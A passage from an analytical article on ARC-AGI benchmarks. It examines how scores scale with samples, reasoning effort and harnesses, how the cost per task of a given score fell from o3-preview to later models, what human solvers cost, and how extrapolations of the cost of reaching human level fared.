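Each sample was the same length in both tests, so all the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer reasoning. The score rose by 11.8 points for 172 times the compute (2.24 tenfold increases), or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase. On the 400 public tasks, the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%, or about four points per tenfold increase in samples. OpenAI has not explained how the system chose its answers from 1,024 samples. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*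 uses o3-preview as its example of parallel sampling, which it describes as ending in a vote or another form of consensus.

For the third measurement, Vahdati and colleagues fitted a straight line to score against the logarithm of cost for ten ARC-AGI-1 systems, which cost between $0.0003 and $44 per task. The slope was 15 points.

| Measurement | What increased | Scores | Points per tenfold increase |
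|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method, no corrections | Programs per task | About 30–37% | About 10 |
| o3-preview | Samples per task | 75.7–87.5% | 5.3 |
| VARC and TRM (median) | Test-time training per task | Up to 40% | 4.7 and 4.2 |
| Vahdati and colleagues' fit | Cost, from one system to another | Ten systems | 15 |

Each tenfold increase in samples solved about a quarter of the tasks o3-preview was still getting wrong, while going from 30% to 40% with Greenblatt's method solved only a seventh of the remaining tasks. So o3-preview's smaller gain, 5.3 points compared with 10, doesn't mean that it made worse use of extra samples. It started at 75.7%, where few unsolved tasks remained, and most of those were probably hard.

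### Slopes across systems

Unlike the others, the slope of 15 describes how scores differ between cheap and expensive systems, which also differ in their models, training and methods. It can therefore be far from the return on spending more on the same system. Suppose an older model scores 40% at $0.10 per task and 45% at $1, while a newer one scores 60% at $1 and 65% at $10. Spending ten times as much on either model adds only five points. But a line from the older model's cheap run to the newer model's expensive run rises 25 points over two tenfold increases, for a slope of 12.5.

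A system that costs more per task can score lower than a cheaper one. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, o3-pro cost $4.16 per ARC-AGI-1 task and scored 59.3%, while o3 cost $0.50 and scored 60.8%. Claude Opus 4 cost more than three times as much as Claude Sonnet 4 and scored about four points lower. Vahdati and colleagues point to a system by Pang that stores useful programs in a library. It scored 77.1% at $3.97 per task, beating systems that cost ten times as much.

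They nevertheless conclude from the slope that reaching 100% by spending more would be prohibitively expensive. The fit can't support this, because none of the ten systems has to follow the line as its budget grows. One might level off well below the line, and a better system might start well above it.

### What o3-preview cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. The estimate went up tenfold and then came most of the way back down:

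| Date of estimate | Price used | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | First estimate | About $20 | About $3,000 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | About $200 | About $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro, $80 per million tokens | $26 | $4,560 |

In April 2025, Mike Knoop defended the higher price. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that he said o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much computing it did per task, though he also called it a proxy. When o3-pro went on sale, its price became available as a comparison from a model closer to o3-preview. Sources that quote $200 or $30,000 use the March 2025 estimate.

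The number of tokens was the same throughout, at about 335,000 per task in the smaller test and 57 million in the larger. Ord (2025) compares the larger figure to writing out the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for each puzzle, and says his ten-year-old can solve one in about four minutes. Changing the token price doesn't affect the slope of 5.3, but it changes how o3-preview compares with other models.

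### Comparisons at equal cost

In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented a chart in which o1's scores reached 32% and o3-preview's reached 88%. Ord, writing for Forethought, objected to the common view that this gain showed three months of progress, because nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. Compared with o1's low setting, o3-preview used more than ten times as much inference compute at its low setting and more than 1,000 times as much at its high setting. The chart's logarithmic axis made these differences look small. Because the two models' costs didn't overlap, readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget.

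The nearly straight lines in OpenAI's o1 charts don't show that o1 did better than brute force, because Brown and colleagues had got similar lines by running a model repeatedly. Ord guessed that it did, but thought OpenAI's published figures offered little evidence for this. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on ARC-AGI tasks, which accounted for an unknown part of the model's lead.

Ord says better evidence would be a new model that levels off at a higher score than the old one, or gains more points for each tenfold increase in compute. His example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip moves it can prove irrelevant. This halves the exponent in the compute the program needs, which would double the slope on such a chart. He regards a curve that only moves to the left as a modest achievement by comparison. He suggests that companies plot old and new models over overlapping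 ranges of cost, alongside curves for brute force and for people.

Later price estimates changed part of this argument. Ord found that at $200 per task, o3-preview was barely above the trend for o1, and said he was less impressed than before. The current estimate of $26 puts o3-preview back near its original position on the chart, clearly above that trend. His complaint about the missing overlap does not depend on the price.

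### Spending relative to a person's cost

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* responds to the broader worry that recent progress depends on ever larger inference budgets. Hiring a person for a ten-hour task costs ten times as much as hiring them for a one-hour task. If an AI system's costs rise in the same proportion, it is doing larger tasks at the same cost relative to a person. The post therefore proposes measuring spending as a fraction of what a person would cost on the same task. Gains that depend on raising this fraction can't continue for long, because the system eventually costs more than the person. According to the post, most recent progress has probably come at a constant fraction, and gains of that kind can be repeated.

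This reply doesn't answer the objection to o3-preview's higher score. Both tests used the same puzzles, so the human cost was the same and the ratio of model cost to human cost rose by the full factor of 172. ARC Prize estimates that paying a person costs roughly $5 per task. By the latest estimate, o3-preview cost about five times that with six samples and about 900 times that with 1,024.

The reply applies better to later models. Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 12 points higher than o3-preview with six samples, and it cost $0.67 per task, about an eighth of the human cost. Part of the drop in cost reflects lower prices and better methods, which the next section covers. The comparison with human cost also depends on how one prices a person's time. Vahdati and colleagues count only a minute or two at median wages, or $0.30 to $0.60 per task, which would make Opus 4.8 slightly more expensive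 than a person.

### When more reasoning costs less

On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning can lower the total bill. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games at several effort settings with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its earlier reasoning:

| Effort | Standard harness: score | Cost | Provider Adapter harness: score | Cost |
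|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, moving from medium to max effort added 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. ARC Prize explains that Astra needed fewer actions at higher effort. The harness calls the model repeatedly during a game, so a longer game uses more calls and more tokens. Suppose a model takes 100 actions to finish a level and uses 2,000 tokens on each, or 200,000 in total. If it uses twice as many tokens per action but needs only 40 actions, the total falls to 160,000.

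Fewer actions also raise the score directly, because RHAE rewards efficiency. If the human baseline in this example is 40 actions, the level score rises from 16% to 100% while the cost falls by a fifth. A test that counted only finished levels would show a smaller gain.

The pattern isn't consistent at the lowest settings. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 at the "none" setting but only 17.5% for $38,166 at low effort.

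The cost of running a model on a static puzzle depends largely on the effort setting and the number of samples, but in a game it also depends on how well the model plays. A chart of game score against total cost therefore mixes the resources put in with the results. The medium and max runs would give a slope of about −91 points per tenfold increase in cost, but cutting Astra's budget wouldn't make it play better. Compute per action would be a more useful horizontal axis.

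The cheapest of these runs cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize's human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

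## How better methods and lower prices reduce the cost of a given score

In December 2024, o3-preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $4,560 per task. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 89.0% at two cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

Running a system with more samples or longer reasoning moves it along its curve of score against cost. DeepSeek's model, for example, scores 84% at low effort and 89% at max effort. A better method or a lower price shifts the whole curve, so the same score costs less or the same money buys a higher score. One can measure the shift by comparing two systems' costs at the same score or their scores at the same cost.

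When returns diminish, score divided by cost is higher for cheaper, lower-scoring runs, even of the same system, so it doesn't measure a shift. The imaginary line used earlier to explain logarithmic axes describes a single system, yet it yields 200 points per dollar at ten cents a task and 0.65 at $100. Vahdati and colleagues report a 60-fold efficiency gap between NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, at 120 points per dollar, and a solver by Johan Land at two points per dollar, but Land's solver scored three times as high.

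### Small solvers trained on the puzzles

Some of the cheapest solvers are tiny neural networks that learn from ARC puzzles alone. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 0% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. TRM runs the same small network repeatedly to revise its working state and its answer. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and scored 20–34%. It has no pretraining and starts learning when it receives a puzzle. It searches for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule.

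TRM's score depends on more than its small network. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) summarizes a later analysis by Roye-Azar and colleagues, which found that TRM's accuracy falls to zero without the separate identifier it learns for each task. TRM also answers 1,000 altered versions of each task, which adds about ten points. A single step of the network reaches about 94% of the final accuracy, so the repeated revision the model is named for contributes little.

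A network with few parameters can use more compute than a much larger one if it runs many more times. At two operations per parameter per cell, a 7-million-parameter network that makes 40 passes over a 900-cell grid for each of 1,000 altered versions uses about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads and writes 5,000 tokens uses 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, about a seventh as much. Training the small network on the puzzle adds more. Showing it 300,000 grids of that size, the larger amount in the test-time training experiments described earlier, would take over 10¹⁶ FLOP even with one pass per grid.

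These solvers can still cost very little money. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network learned from the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. The 67 cents works out to about a sixth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks, but that average depends on attempting all the puzzles in one run. Someone with a single new puzzle would have to pay for most of the training again or find a way to adapt the finished network.

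The cost per task can also leave out expensive preparation. NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per task, but that figure excludes the work of generating new puzzles beforehand. Its developers first built a system that mixed concepts from existing puzzles to make new ones, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the system produced 103,000 validated puzzles.

Specialised solvers have since lost much of their cost advantage to general models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 33.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.23 per task, nearly ten points more than NVARC at about the same cost. DeepSeek's model then scored 61.4% at $0.04 per task. On ARC-AGI-1, Vakde's network still costs about a tenth as much as DeepSeek's model, but it solves half as many tasks, and it solves only 7% of tasks on ARC-AGI-2.

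### Loops that propose and test rules

A program can prompt a language model to propose a rule, run the rule on the example pairs, and have the model revise it if the outputs are wrong. Greenblatt's GPT-4o system included one round of revision. Jeremy Berman's systems repeat the process over several generations. In the 2024 version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote Python programs, and the system scored them on the examples and selected the best for revision. The 2025 version used Grok 4 and replaced the Python programs with plain English instructions.

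| System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2024) | ARC-AGI-1, public | 50% | About $400 |
| Berman (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | About $29 |
| Berman (2025) | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang (2025) | ARC-AGI-1 | 77.1% | $2.56 or $3.97 |
| Moghe and Chin (2026) | ARC-AGI-1, public | 67.25% | $0.62 |
| Land (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| Poetiq (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $30.57 |
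| Land (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Vahdati and colleagues credit the 26-point gain between Berman's 2024 and 2025 versions to the switch from code to English. But Berman also changed the model, and the newer one, Grok 4, scored 66.7% on its own at $1.01 per task. Berman's loop added about 13 points to that at eight times the cost, or 14 points per tenfold increase in cost. Most of the 26-point gain may therefore have come from the newer model.

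Pang's system saves money by reusing programs that worked on earlier tasks. It built a library of 538 programs from 1,000 training tasks, which reduced the number of calls to the language model from 36 to 10 per task. Vahdati and colleagues put its cost at $3.97 per task, while Moghe and Chin put it at $2.56. Both figures are less than half of Berman's cost per task, though Pang's score was 2.5 points lower.

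Moghe and Chin kept the language model the same and changed only the program around it, so their experiment separates the effect of the method from that of the model. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its extended reasoning switched off:

| Method | Score on 400 public tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.5% | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning in one answer | 30.0% | – |
| Explorers, then a program writer | 57.5% | $0.25 |
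| The same, with new exploration after failures | 67.25% | $0.62 |

In the third method, five copies of the model study the examples separately and describe the patterns they find. Another copy reads all five descriptions, writes a Python program and tests it on the examples. Moghe and Chin found that when the system had written a correct program, it nearly always picked it. Its choices achieved about 95% of the score that perfect selection would have. They concluded that the system needed a wider range of ideas, so in the fourth method, the copy that writes the program can ask new copies to study the examples when the rule behind its program fails, and it gives them a summary of what went wrong. This added 9.75 points for two and a half times the cost.

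Letting the program writer revise its program after a failed test made little difference. When Moghe and Chin removed this step from the third method, the score fell by only 0.75 points, whereas removing a scratchpad for private reasoning lowered it by 5.75. A model that has misread the rule tends to keep adjusting the details of the wrong idea. Revision had helped Greenblatt's system much more, perhaps because thousands of attempted corrections per task gave it many chances to replace a bad first idea.

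Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, likewise reports that repeated revision lowered the score by making the candidate answers more alike. Land's solver therefore produces up to 29 answers independently, without revising them. It reasons over text for some, reasons over images for others and writes code for the rest, and it stops early if the first answers agree. Three language models then judge the reasoning behind every answer and choose their top two. A judge can pick a correct answer that appears only once, which a majority vote would reject. On the public tasks, judging solved seven more test cases than voting and accounted for 13% of the cost.

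Land's 72.9% was 18.7 points above GPT-5.2 Pro, at about two and a half times the cost. In the same month, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% at $3.64 per task without a solver, and Gemini 3 Deep Think passed Land's score with 84.6% at $13.62. An earlier version of Deep Think had scored 45.1% at $77.16. A solver built around a model can reach a given score some months before a model does so alone, but these solvers have generally cost much more to run.

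### What the harness keeps

A game of ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of actions, so a player has to remember what it has learned. The harness determines how much of its work a model can remember. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

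The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. In a longer game, the model would lose the early experiments from which it had learned the rules.

OpenAI's two settings address these losses. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking, and compaction summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Together they raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, about a threefold gain, and cut output tokens to a sixth. The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it isn't a fair baseline for the 38.3%. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, about ten points above the improved model and within momom2's range of 40–80%.

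ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that differ in the same two features. The Provider Adapter has both, while the Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these came from runs at different effort settings. At max effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third. At medium effort, it raised the score by 60 percentage points and cut the cost by 60%.

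Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter shifted Astra's whole cost-score curve. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter for $23,457, less than the cost of its best Standard run. Across public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens because the model no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

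Harnesses can also supply skills or knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. Retained reasoning and compaction meet Chollet's condition that settings be general, because OpenAI uses both in its own products. According to The Decoder, Chollet also rules out software custom-made to solve the test. That would exclude Berman's and Land's solvers, although ARC Prize verified Land's scores on the older tests.

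Some results are harder to attribute to the model alone. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. The harness came from an outside group that had helped to test ARC-AGI-3. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The harness did not contain these programs, so the model had to infer the rules itself. But human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

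The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, including how well they decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter gives a better estimate of what a score costs, because it runs each model with its maker's normal features, as a customer could. It also seems closer to the conditions for human players, who could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Comparing the two scores does not show whether success with either harness carries over to unfamiliar kinds of game.

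### The 390-fold fall

In December 2025, ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize called this a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year, compared with o3-preview's larger run (quoted in Willison 2025, *GPT-5.2*). Vahdati and colleagues argue that the fall in cost came mostly from running fewer samples in parallel, and that the newer model did not reason much more efficiently.

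| System | Score | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | $80 | $4,560 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | $80 | About $27 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | Up to about 69,000 output tokens | $168 | $11.64 |

Using fewer samples seems to explain much of the fall in cost, but it can't explain how the score stayed high. Going from 1,024 samples to six reduced o3-preview's cost about 170-fold, and GPT-5.2 Pro cost a further 2.3 times less, which makes the total reduction about 390-fold. But cutting the samples also reduced o3-preview's score to 75.7%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored almost 15 points more than that for less money.

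Comparing the models at equal cost shows this more clearly. Extending o3-preview's slope of 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost down to $11.64 per task gives a score of about 74%, nearly 17 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. On the same slope, o3-preview would have needed about $17,000 per task to reach 90.5%, so the cost of that score would have fallen about 1,400-fold. That figure is only a rough guide because it assumes the slope would have stayed constant beyond the tested range.

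The number of billed tokens may also understate how much computation GPT-5.2 Pro used. At $168 per million output tokens, $11.64 buys at most about 69,000, slightly more than o3-preview used for a single sample. But OpenAI has not said how GPT-5.2 Pro works, and may run several samples for each answer without billing for their tokens separately. Hidden computation is one possible reason that GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost twelve times as much as those of the standard GPT-5.2, which are $14 per million. Vahdati and colleagues give sample counts for o3-preview but not for GPT-5.2 Pro, so their explanation remains an inference.

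The size of the fall also depends on the cost estimate used for o3-preview. The fall would be about 260-fold with the first estimate, $3,000 per task, and about 1,700-fold with the $20,000 that Chollet and colleagues gave in the ARC-AGI-2 paper.

Costs continued to fall after GPT-5.2 Pro:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task | Fall from $4,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390-fold |
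| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 2,400-fold |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | 27,000-fold |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | About 230,000-fold |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7%, slightly below o3-preview's 87.5%, so part of the fall in cost comes from the lower score. On o3-preview's line, a score of 84.7% would have cost about $1,400, so the fall at an equal score is about 8,000-fold. The DeepSeek figure needs no such adjustment, but its two-cent price is rounded, so the true fall could be from about 180,000-fold to 300,000-fold.

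Part of each shift may come from more practice on this kind of puzzle. OpenAI trained o3-preview on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and Vahdati and colleagues note that outsiders can't see what data companies used for their later models. Training on many similar puzzles would make each new one cheaper to solve, but it would move some of the cost from inference to training, which the cost per task doesn't include. The low prices also haven't carried over to the newest test, ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's next Flash model scored 5.81% on it, compared with 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

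### Price per token and price per task

The cost of a task is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token, so it can fall even when the price per token rises. GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost about twice as much as the $80 assumed for o3-preview, but it used about 800 times fewer of them.

A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more if each token is priced higher. On ARC-AGI-2, the standard GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72, a gain of 1.3 points for about eight times the cost. If output tokens made up the whole bill, the standard model used about 136,000 per task and the Pro model about 94,000.

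General estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ partly because some measure the price per token and others the cost of running a whole test. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token of a model able to reach a given score fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used the cost of running a whole test and found a smaller fall of five- to tenfold a year. The price per token doesn't reflect any increase in the number of tokens used. If a reasoning model costs a fiftieth as much per token as an older model but uses ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only fivefold.

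The cost of a given score on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen faster than the median or the range would suggest, but the rate depends heavily on the starting point. From o3-preview's larger run to DeepSeek's model, the cost fell about 2,000-fold a year. From the smaller run, which scored 75.7% at about $27, it fell about 90-fold a year, and DeepSeek's model scored higher than that run. The larger run was an unusually expensive way to gain 12 points, so almost any later method would look efficient by comparison.

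The estimated fall in cost on ARC-AGI-2 also depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% less than eight months later, at about 1/390 of the cost. It cost about 1/48 as much as the standard GPT-5.2, which had nearly the same score as the Pro version. A fair estimate should start from the cheapest system that could reach the score at the time.

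Retail prices can fall for reasons unrelated to how a model reasons. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Running the same model more efficiently also lowers costs. OpenAI reports that it cut the cost of serving its models by spreading work more evenly across its computers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that performs the model's calculations. Such savings lower the cost per task only if a company passes them on to customers.

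Companies now compete on the price of reaching each score as well as on the highest score. In November 2026, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in most of OpenAI's launch charts, its new models and Anthropic's reached similar maximum scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score at a much lower price. OpenAI chose which tests to show, so the charts are weak evidence of a general advantage.

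### What a human solver costs

AI systems had become cheaper than people on the static puzzles by mid-2026, whichever human cost one uses. The date when they did so is less clear, because published figures for a person's cost range from $0.30 to $17 per task:

| Cost per task | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $0.30–0.60 | One to two minutes of work at median wages |
| $2 | Pay per task attempted in the H-ARC study of ARC-AGI-1, without the bonus |
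| $5 | ARC Prize's rough price for a solved task, equal to the bonus it paid |
| $17 | Attendance fees and bonuses in the ARC-AGI-2 study |

The lowest figure counts only the time spent on the puzzle, at an implied wage of about $18 an hour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* gives an average of 2.3 minutes per task, which would cost about $0.69 at that wage, or about $1.10 per success if 62% of attempts succeed. This is a reasonable estimate for someone already at work with many puzzles to solve, but it leaves out the cost of recruiting people and bringing them to a test centre.

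ARC Prize used the $5 figure in December 2024, when it judged o3-preview too expensive to compete with people but predicted that this would soon change. The figure excludes the $115 to $150 that people received for attending. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* explains that the $17 figure includes both payments and that ARC Prize considers $2 to $5 more realistic.

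The study's published totals allow a rough check of the $17 figure. At an average attendance fee of $132.50, 515 sessions cost about $68,000. With bonuses added, that is about $8 for each of the 13,405 attempts at a test input, or $13 per input solved. Some tasks have more than one test input, so solving a whole task would cost more. The $17 therefore looks more like the cost of a solved task than of an attempted one, and much of it pays for attendance.

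Whether a system such as GPT-5.2 Pro costs less than a person depends on which of these figures is used. At $11.64 per ARC-AGI-1 task, it cost less than the $17 figure, but more than twice the $5 figure and at least 19 times the cost of one or two minutes' work. On ARC-AGI-2, the standard GPT-5.2 cost $1.90, which was less than the $5 bonus but several times as much as the working time alone. DeepSeek cost four cents, less than all of these figures, and scored slightly above the human average of 60%.

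People are still cheaper than AI on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt, which works out to about $35 per finished game, including the $5 bonus, if 42% of attempts succeed, as they did on the public games. Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game, nine times as much, although it finished nearly all the games and usually took fewer actions than people did.

A comparison of energy would favour people much more. ARC Prize calculates that a brain running on 20 watts uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game attempted. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's $315, because the retail price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that AI systems use a million to ten million times as much energy as a person per puzzle, but they assume power on the scale of megawatts. That assumption cannot hold for DeepSeek's model,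 because its two cents per task would buy only about 0.1 kilowatt-hours at the electricity price ARC Prize used. This is about 150 times the energy a brain uses in two minutes.

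## Estimating the compute and time needed to reach human level

In December 2024, o3-preview's scores at two budgets allowed a rough estimate of the cost of matching a very good human on ARC-AGI-1. Extrapolating from those scores to 98% gives a cost between about $450,000 and $2.5 billion per task, depending on the curve used. By March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at 52 cents per task, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

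Estimates of this kind have five steps:

1. Choose a human line, the score that will count as human level.
2. Choose a measure of compute, such as training FLOP, samples per task or cost per task.
3. Fit a curve to the known scores and extend it to the human line. This gives the compute that today's system would need.
4. Estimate how fast better methods and lower prices shift the curve, so that the same score needs less each year.
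5. Estimate how fast spending grows, and find the date when the budget meets the requirement.

Suppose today's system would need *R* times its current budget, the requirement falls by a factor of *s* each year, and the budget grows by a factor of *g*. The wait is then:

years = log₁₀(*R*) / (log₁₀(*s*) + log₁₀(*g*))

### Three curves through two points

ARC Prize measured o3-preview at 75.7% for $26 per task. With 172 times the compute, or 2.24 tenfold increases, it scored 87.5% for $4,560 per task. The human level used here is 98%, the higher of the scores from the first two people to try the private tasks.

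If scores keep rising at o3-preview's rate of 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost, gaining the remaining 10.5 points would take 10.5 / 5.3 = 2.0 tenfold increases. That is about 98 times the cost, or roughly $450,000 per task.

A logistic curve is an S-curve on which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A score of 75.7% means odds of 3.1 to 1, and 87.5% means odds of 7 to 1. The odds therefore grew 2.25-fold over 2.24 tenfold increases in compute, or 1.436-fold per tenfold increase. A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, seven times the odds at 87.5%. On this curve, reaching 98% takes another ln(7) / ln(1.436) = 5.4 tenfold increases and costs about $1.1 billion per task.

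The power law for repeated attempts is another candidate, because all of o3-preview's extra compute went into more samples. On that curve, −ln(score) falls by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in compute. It fell from 0.278 to 0.134 between the two tests. Reaching 0.020, the value for a human-level score, would take 5.7 more tenfold increases.

| Target on ARC-AGI-1 | Straight line | Logistic curve | Power law |
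|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (grand prize threshold) | $1,500 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 97% (one early tester) | $290,000 | $77 million | $140 million |
| 98% (the other early tester) | $450,000 | $1.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 100% | $1.1 million | Never | Never |

The three curves give nearly the same estimate at 85%, which lies between the two measurements, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 5,000 at 98%. The two measurements can't show which curve is right, because all three curves pass exactly through both. Raising the human-level threshold from 97% to 98% multiplies the logistic estimate by 14. If the threshold is the average human score of 60.2%, no extrapolation is needed, because o3-preview passed it with six samples.

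Even the straight-line estimate is imprecise. The test had 100 tasks, so the gain of 11.8 points has a standard error of about three points, which puts the number of tenfold increases anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7. It is also possible that no amount of compute would be enough. ARC Prize observes that models' scores typically level off as reasoning time increases, and they could level off below 98%.

The dates below assume that the cost of a given score falls tenfold a year and that developers double what they are willing to spend per task each year. The tenfold rate is the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for whole tests. Starting from $4,560 in December 2024, the straight line reaches 98% after 2.0 / 1.3 = 1.5 years, in mid-2026. The logistic curve reaches that score in early 2029, and the power law a few months later.

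### Why the cost estimate failed

The straight-line extrapolation would look accurate if judged only by its date, which was only a few months late, but it greatly overestimated the cost. It predicted spending of about $13,000 per task in mid-2026, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about 25,000 times less.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result doesn't show which curve described o3-preview, because nobody ran o3-preview at $450,000 a task. A drop in token prices can't explain the error. If the straight line were right, o3-preview would have needed about 5.6 billion tokens per task to score 98%. For those tokens to cost 52 cents, the price would have to be about a hundredth of a cent per million, compared with the $80 in ARC Prize's estimate.

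The assumption that the system would stay the same was wrong. The fitted curves describe what happens when someone buys more samples from o3-preview. Extending the straight line down to 52 cents gives a score of about 67%, which is 31 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The calculation allows for new models only through the shift rate, and a tenfold fall in cost each year was much too slow. The cost would have to fall by a factor of more than 50,000 a year to get from $450,000 to 52 cents in 15 months.

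A second check, using scores from November 2025, suggests that the shift is also uneven. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 continued a straight line drawn through earlier models, while Google's new models did not. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task, and a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% at what the post presumes was $44.26. These nearly match o3-preview's two scores, at about 1/50 and 1/100 of the cost. Between the two Gemini results, the score rises 6.4 points per tenfold increase in cost, not far from o3-preview's 5.3, although the Gemini figure compares two different systems and one of the costs is a guess.

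In those 11 months, the curve moved far to the left but kept roughly the same slope. Extending the new line would have put 98% at about $1,900 per task. At the same rate of shift, that cost would have taken about 20 months to fall to 52 cents, but it took at most four. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the old scores cheaper and also removed most of the steep rise in cost between 87.5% and 98%.

### What GPT-4o would have needed

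Greenblatt made a similar calculation in 2024, before any reasoning model existed. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, the score rose by three points with each doubling of the number of programs, and a round of corrections then fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If both patterns continued, an assumption Greenblatt called dubious, reaching 70% would take 2²¹ (about two million) programs per task. The system used about 8,000 programs per task, at a cost of roughly $400, so two million would have cost about $100,000.

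Nobody had measured how well typical online workers do on the public test set when Greenblatt guessed 70%. LeGris and colleagues later found that such workers averaged 64.2% with three attempts, the same number of attempts as Greenblatt's system. Using 64.2% as the human level cuts the estimated number of programs needed about fivefold, to roughly 400,000.

He did not expect anyone to reach human level by sampling alone. He thought GPT-4o's main handicaps were poor vision, which often failed to read the colours in a grid of more than 12 by 12 cells, and simple coding errors. His predictions therefore concern better training and better models:

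| Greenblatt's prediction | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers with a year, $10 million of compute and GPT-4o to fine-tune could beat typical online workers for under $100 per task | 70% | Apparently untested, but o3-preview beat them for about $22 |
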